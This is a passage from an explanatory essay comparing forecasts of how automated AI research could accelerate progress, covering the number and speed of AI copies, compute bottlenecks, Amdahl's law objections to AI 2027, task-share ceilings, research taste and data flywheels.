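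Even a good estimate for human teams might not apply to copies. New employees need months of training, while a new copy starts with everything the others know. But two copies are more likely than two people to have the same idea at the same time.

The choice of the exponent λ matters most in forecasts that rely on the number of copies. In the cautious scenario of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI research effort grows fivefold every year for a decade after AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in total. If that growth consisted entirely of extra copies, it would multiply effective research effort by about 80,000 if λ is 0.7, but by only about 630 if λ is 0.4.

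### Scarce computing power for experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this with a formula from economics. If L is the amount of research labour, K the computing power for experiments and Y the pace of progress, all equal to 1 today, then

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

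The parameter ρ describes how well labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If ρ is negative, progress has a maximum speed, however much labour a company adds:

| ρ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 30 | no limit |

This bottleneck applies to fast copies as well as numerous ones, and narrows the gap between them. With λ at 0.7, thirty copies at thirty times human speed count for 2.8 times as much labour as 900 copies at human speed. But if ρ is −0.2, the thirty fast copies speed up progress by a factor of 8.1, compared with 6.3 for the 900, an advantage of about 30%.

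The case for a severe bottleneck starts with AI research's dependence on experiments. Thinking can improve the choice and design of experiments, but eventually every chip is running the best experiment anyone can devise. Each advance then takes more experiments as ideas get harder to find, so progress slows. Sceptics also cite a study of American manufacturing, whose estimate of how well labour substitutes for machinery corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. In AI research, that value would limit progress to about six times its present pace. Estimates from across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a limit between about 2 and 100 times the present pace.

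Forethought gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck in AI research:

- The economic estimates mostly come from situations where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two. Nobody has tested the formula for a change of a thousandfold.
- They measure the effect of having more workers. Smarter workers might waste fewer experiments.
- Over longer periods, businesses reorganise to make better use of whatever they have in abundance. Fast AI researchers might do so in days or weeks.
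- As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments at a given level of AI capability.

A sceptic can answer the last point by saying that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs matter. More efficient algorithms don't allow more of these experiments if companies use the savings to train better models. Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, which reduced the number of such experiments the world could run.

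*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, used data on what AI companies spend on staff and computing to estimate how well labour can substitute for computing power. Labour appeared to be a good substitute when they counted total computing power, but almost no substitute when they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models. The data are patchy, and Whitfill and Wu had to construct some of the figures for wages and research computing themselves.

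The dispute therefore depends largely on whether small experiments show what will work at full scale. If they do, a thousand copies can learn a great deal from a fixed stock of chips, but if small-scale results often fail to hold at full scale, the copies will spend most of their time waiting for a few large runs. Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that, despite the bottleneck, effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

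### Thirty copies at thirty times human speed

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) imagines a company that replaces each of its human researchers with thirty equally capable AI systems, each thinking thirty times as fast as a person. Computing power stays fixed. The model sets ρ to 0, so there is no absolute ceiling, and gives labour and computing power equal weight. The pace of progress then rises with the square root of effective labour:

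$$\left(s \times n^{0.6}\right)^{0.5}$$

Running 30 times faster multiplies progress by 5.5, and having 30 times as many copies multiplies it by 2.8, for a combined factor of about 15. If the company instead ran 900 copies at human speed, the formula would give a factor of 7.7, and one copy at 900 times human speed would give a factor of 30.

Forethought compared this with several other estimates. Five AI researchers it cites guessed that such a workforce would speed up overall AI progress 2 to 20 times, with an average of about 5. If algorithms account for half of all progress, that average corresponds to a speed-up of about 10 times for algorithms alone. The simulation draws the initial speed-up from a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements by then.

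Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how many times software doubles in quality when cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates if that number is above 1 and slows if it is below. Forethought starts from an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and raises it to 4, because better training also makes models more capable and because companies keep improving them after training. Forethought then lowers the estimate to 1.2, because the number of chips no longer increases and the easy ideas run out. Each adjustment is partly a guess, and the final estimate is only slightly above 1.

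In the simulations, the explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing ten years into one. Forethought says it doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers.

The simulation cannot show which of these gains need a better AI model, because it converts every improvement into an equivalent number of copies. If a new AI model speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, the simulation records either change as one doubling. The simulation also starts from AI that can do everything a human researcher does, which present models cannot do.

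### Trammell's ceiling

If the exponent λ is fixed, enough researchers can in principle produce any pace of progress. With λ at 0.4, for example, making progress a hundred times faster takes 100,000 times as many researchers. Trammell objects that no number of present-day engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

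Trammell therefore proposes that effective research is limited by whichever is scarcer, research inputs or "parallelization technology". The latter includes anything that helps people or copies divide work and combine the results, such as a good simulator of the factory, which would let many engineers test changes at once. In symbols,

$$R_{\text{effective}} = \min(R, B)$$

where B is the most research effort that present tools can put to use at one time. If B is enough for 10,000 copies, the next 90,000 contribute nothing until somebody improves the tools.

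Two things keep B finite in AI research. The first is the serial depth of experiments. A company with more chips can run more experiments side by side, but it needs faster chips or some other technical advance to finish each one sooner. The second is the need to coordinate thinking. A million copies must make plans that do not overlap, learn from one another's results and divide themselves sensibly among the promising directions. Trammell expects a large one-time gain when machines take over from people, because copies can share code and records without years of training. That gain would raise the ceiling, but a fast-growing population of copies could still reach it.

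Faster copies would help with coordination, since each could read and plan more in a day, but they would not shorten a three-month training run.

What follows depends on how quickly B grows once AI does all the research:

| Growth of parallelization technology | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs | An explosion, as in the usual models |
| Slower than research inputs but faster than technology in general | An explosion, but a slower one |
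| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Perhaps a higher growth rate, but no endless acceleration |

All three cases assume that algorithms improve fast enough for the usual models to predict an explosion. If algorithms improve more slowly than that, there is no explosion, with or without a ceiling.

Trammell has no measurement of B or its growth. Researchers have usually been scarcer than ways to use them, so past data provide little evidence of where the ceiling lies. Trammell still considers a technological explosion likely, but argues that historical growth rates alone cannot show when it would come.

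### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question without a growth model. They compare three companies that have the same total amount of computing power:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Employees | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of researchers | None better than the present median | Like those of a leading AI company | All about as good as the best |

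AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who think fifty times as fast as people, so each does fifty years of thinking in a year. SlowCorp is an ordinary company changed in the opposite direction.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If having worse, slower and fewer researchers would reduce progress that much, then having better, faster and more numerous ones should increase it to a similar extent. Greenblatt's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do far worse than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp would do only slightly better has to explain why improvements in staffing would stop helping much at just the present level.

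The numbers of employees allow for a penalty that grows with team size. Going from 800 to 4,000 people with an exponent of 0.7 multiplies effective labour by 3.1, and going from 4,000 to 200,000 with an exponent of 0.3 multiplies it by 3.2. Multiplying each by the fiftyfold change in speed gives roughly 155 and 160 times the effective labour. With Forethought's square root, each step would make progress about 12 or 13 times as fast, before any change in quality. This roughly agrees with Greenblatt's guesses, but it is hardly independent evidence, since both rest on intuitions about the same few parameters.

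There are several reasons why the two steps might not be alike:

- **Starting costs.** People take days to get into a problem, so a week may be worth much less than a fiftieth of a year. Fifty years may not be worth much more than fifty times one year.
- **The best researchers.** SlowCorp loses the few people who may have most of the important ideas. AutomatedCorp mainly improves everybody else.
- **Balance.** A farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows far less wheat, but one with a hundred times as much water hardly gains. AI companies may likewise have a sensible balance of staff and chips already. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt this, because the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without making extra researchers useless.
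- **Habits.** SlowCorp would have over 600,000 chips per employee and no experience of working that way. A company that had always had slow staff and plentiful chips would have automated much more of its research, and nobody knows how well it would do.

Greenblatt and Lifland answer such doubts with another thought experiment. Suppose aliens think fifty times more slowly than people and have no researchers better than our median, but have as many chips as we do. They could imagine the same three companies, with themselves as NormalCorp and us as something close to AutomatedCorp. If they concluded that faster and better researchers would hardly help, they would be wrong. Without specific evidence that returns diminish at the human level, we have no reason to trust the same conclusion about ourselves.

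AI researchers often say they want more chips, while the aliens would have more than they could use. This suggests that computing power limits human researchers more than it would limit the aliens, but it does not show how much faster research could still become.

The comparison also sets aside how long experiments take and how similar the copies are, both of which matter for copies of a fixed model. Greenblatt and Lifland tell the reader to ignore any advantage AutomatedCorp would get from fifty years of running experiments. In reality, a training run lasting five of those years would have to fit into a tenth of a year on fifty times as many chips, which is possible only if enough of it can run in parallel. They also set aside any trouble SlowCorp might have running enough of its computing in parallel. They assume that the AI researchers are varied enough to find the best ideas, whereas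 experiments with present models show that copies share many of their mistakes. Since speed, numbers and quality all change together, we could not tell how much each contributes even if the guess of 20 were accurate.

### AI 2027 and Amdahl's law

The forecast AI 2027, which Lifland helped write, depends on far larger speed-ups. Its middle estimates start from a superhuman coder, an AI that does any programming task as well as an AI company's best engineer but much faster and more cheaply. They then give the time that human researchers would need for each further stage with no increase in computing power:

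| Next stage | Time for people alone | Speed-up from AI at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 |

At the speed-ups in the last column, these 117 years of work would take less than two.

Steve Newman's essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that such speed-ups require nearly everything in AI research to become faster. The work includes collecting data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety, as well as writing code. In *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, Newman imagines 200 activities, with AI far better than people at 150, moderately better at 40 and of little help with the other 10. If those 10 make up 1% of the work, progress can become at most 100 times as fast. The 2,000-fold speed-up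 eventually forecast in AI 2027 would require less than 0.05% of the work to remain at its old pace.

AI 2027 had already answered part of this. It argued that research could become more than twice as fast if AI chose much better experiments, even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not shorten that time at all. Newman replied that AI would probably develop the judgement to choose such experiments late, and that this judgement can't make up for every slow activity.

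Greenblatt replied that Newman had overlooked speed. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher matches the best people at every part of the job and works faster. If it does the ten difficult activities no better than a person but thirty times as fast, the limit rises from 100 to 3,000. This holds even if the activities cannot be divided among copies, because a single fast copy finishes them sooner.

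In *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman accepted this and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But building a superhuman researcher may take longer if an AI must match experts at every activity to count as one. Newman's doubts are now about how quickly AI will master messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and whether it can work around limited supplies of chips, data and human expertise.

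Although the reply holds for time spent thinking, it doesn't cover time spent waiting for experiments. If 1% of the original time goes to training runs that can't be shortened, the overall speed-up is again limited to a factor of 100, however fast the researchers think. Greenblatt accepts that computing power could still be a bottleneck, and considers AI 2027's speed-ups too high. Newman's original objection also still applies to present models, because they do worse than people at some research activities, and speeding up a model that chooses poor experiments doesn't improve its choices.

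### What freshmen cannot replace

The growth models above assume that all research effort can be combined into a single number, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli rejects this assumption, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and lets α be the share that AI can perform at all. Even with unlimited AI labour on those tasks, total research cannot exceed

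$$L\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where L is now the number of human researchers and σ measures how well extra work on some tasks makes up for too little on others. If it cannot make up for it at all, σ is 0 and the formula is the limit from Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's main calculation uses 0.61. With L set to 1, the ceilings are:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
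|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 134,000 |

For a fixed model with fixed tools, α does not change, so running the model faster or making more copies cannot raise the ceiling. How much this matters depends on σ, which nobody has measured for research tasks.

Tadepalli finds that when AI does improve, an explosion needs two kinds of progress. Models must learn to do more of the tasks, and each chip must supply more AI labour on the tasks they can already do. The return on each kind is the number of doublings that one doubling of cumulative research produces, and both returns must exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the ceiling that rises as models learn new tasks, and 1.07 for the supply of labour. So if recent trends continue, the amount of AI labour is more likely to be the constraint than the range of tasks AI can do.

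These estimates are very uncertain. Tadepalli found that both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion. The estimate for new tasks uses METR's measurements of mostly software tasks and assumes that a model can do every task below a certain length and none above it. Epoch AI's tests suggest that judgement can also be an obstacle. The analysis leaves out computing power for experiments, and counts doing the same task better as an increase in the amount of labour. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by Benjamin Jones, uses a similar approach for research in general. In it, AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of bottlenecks.

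### Research taste

Research taste, the skill of deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, is a form of quality that matters especially when chips are scarce. If better choices make every experiment ten times as informative, that has the same effect as ten times as many chips. In the formula for labour and computing power with ρ at −0.2, this would raise the maximum pace from 32 to 320.

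Estimates of how much taste could improve are opinions. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median estimate was that progress would become six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. Newman quotes a reply suggesting that much better taste and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of computing power over 100 times as useful. This estimate assumes that the best employees use chips about ten times as well as the median and that AI could go twice as far again, though nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible.

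A puzzle from *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an older essay by Newman, shows when speed can replace insight. Two cyclists 20 miles apart ride towards each other at 10 miles per hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 until they meet. One can find how far the fly goes by adding up infinitely many shorter and shorter trips, starting with 12 miles and then 2.4, or by noticing that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. According to a well-known story, the mathematician John von Neumann gave the answer at once and said he had summed the series.

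Von Neumann's speed was enough because he knew a long method that worked. In research, the long method may be to try every plausible experiment, which takes chips as well as thinking. Many copies can look for a better experiment by reasoning alone, but if they share poor research taste, they may all choose the wrong one.

### Comparing the three routes

Few forecasts rely on only one of speed, numbers and quality, but they differ in which one does most of the work:

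| Route | What it assumes | Who relies on it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The model can already do every necessary step, and thinking takes most of the time | Greenblatt and Lifland, and AI 2027 in part | Much faster copies finish real research projects hardly any sooner |
| Numbers | Work divides, copies differ enough, and somebody can recognise good results | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and most growth models | Progress levels off at a few dozen agents even when chips are plentiful |
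| Quality | New models keep learning the tasks and judgement that old ones lack | The later stages of AI 2027, and Tadepalli for one of two conditions | New models get no more out of each experiment, or the same tasks keep needing people |

Companies could test the first row now by giving the same research project to a model at standard speed and in its fastest mode. Trammell's proposed experiment would test the second. For the third, Newman suggests listing all the activities in AI research and tracking how much AI speeds up each one. If more and more activities show at least a modest gain, bottlenecks are probably easing. Large gains on a few activities and none on the rest would suggest that the bottlenecks remain.

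A negative result would not rule out a route permanently. Better tools could let more agents work together, and a later model might benefit from extra time even if the current one does not. The results would show only what greater speed or more copies can do for the model tested, which is enough for a forecast about a fixed model.

### When the model is no longer fixed

Companies can also use many copies to produce training data for a better model. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of mathematical problem once in 1,000 attempts:

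1. The company takes 10,000 such problems and makes 1,000 attempts at each.
2. A proof checker accepts at least one solution for about 6,300 of them.
3. The company trains the model on these solutions, which might raise its success rate on similar problems to one in ten.
4. Ten attempts are now worth about as much as 1,000 were before. If the success rate on harder problems has also risen, from one in a million to one in 10,000, say, the company can repeat the process with those.

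From step 3 on, the model is no longer fixed. Many copies and a reliable check have produced a more capable model, and every later copy starts with that capability.

Forethought mentions such a "data flywheel" as a way to improve AI that may not need large experiments. In its other study, Forethought guesses that better material than human experts get, including demonstrations of superhuman work, could make learning at least 3 and perhaps 300 times as efficient. No experiment supports a particular figure in that range. The evidence on step 4 is also mixed, since training in the reinforcement learning experiments described earlier often made success more frequent without making many new problems solvable.

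The process works best where a program can check the answers. Without a check, a company might train the model on whatever answer most copies give, which would strengthen their shared mistakes. More copies can shorten the search in step 1, but the next round can't use the better model until the training in step 3 is done.
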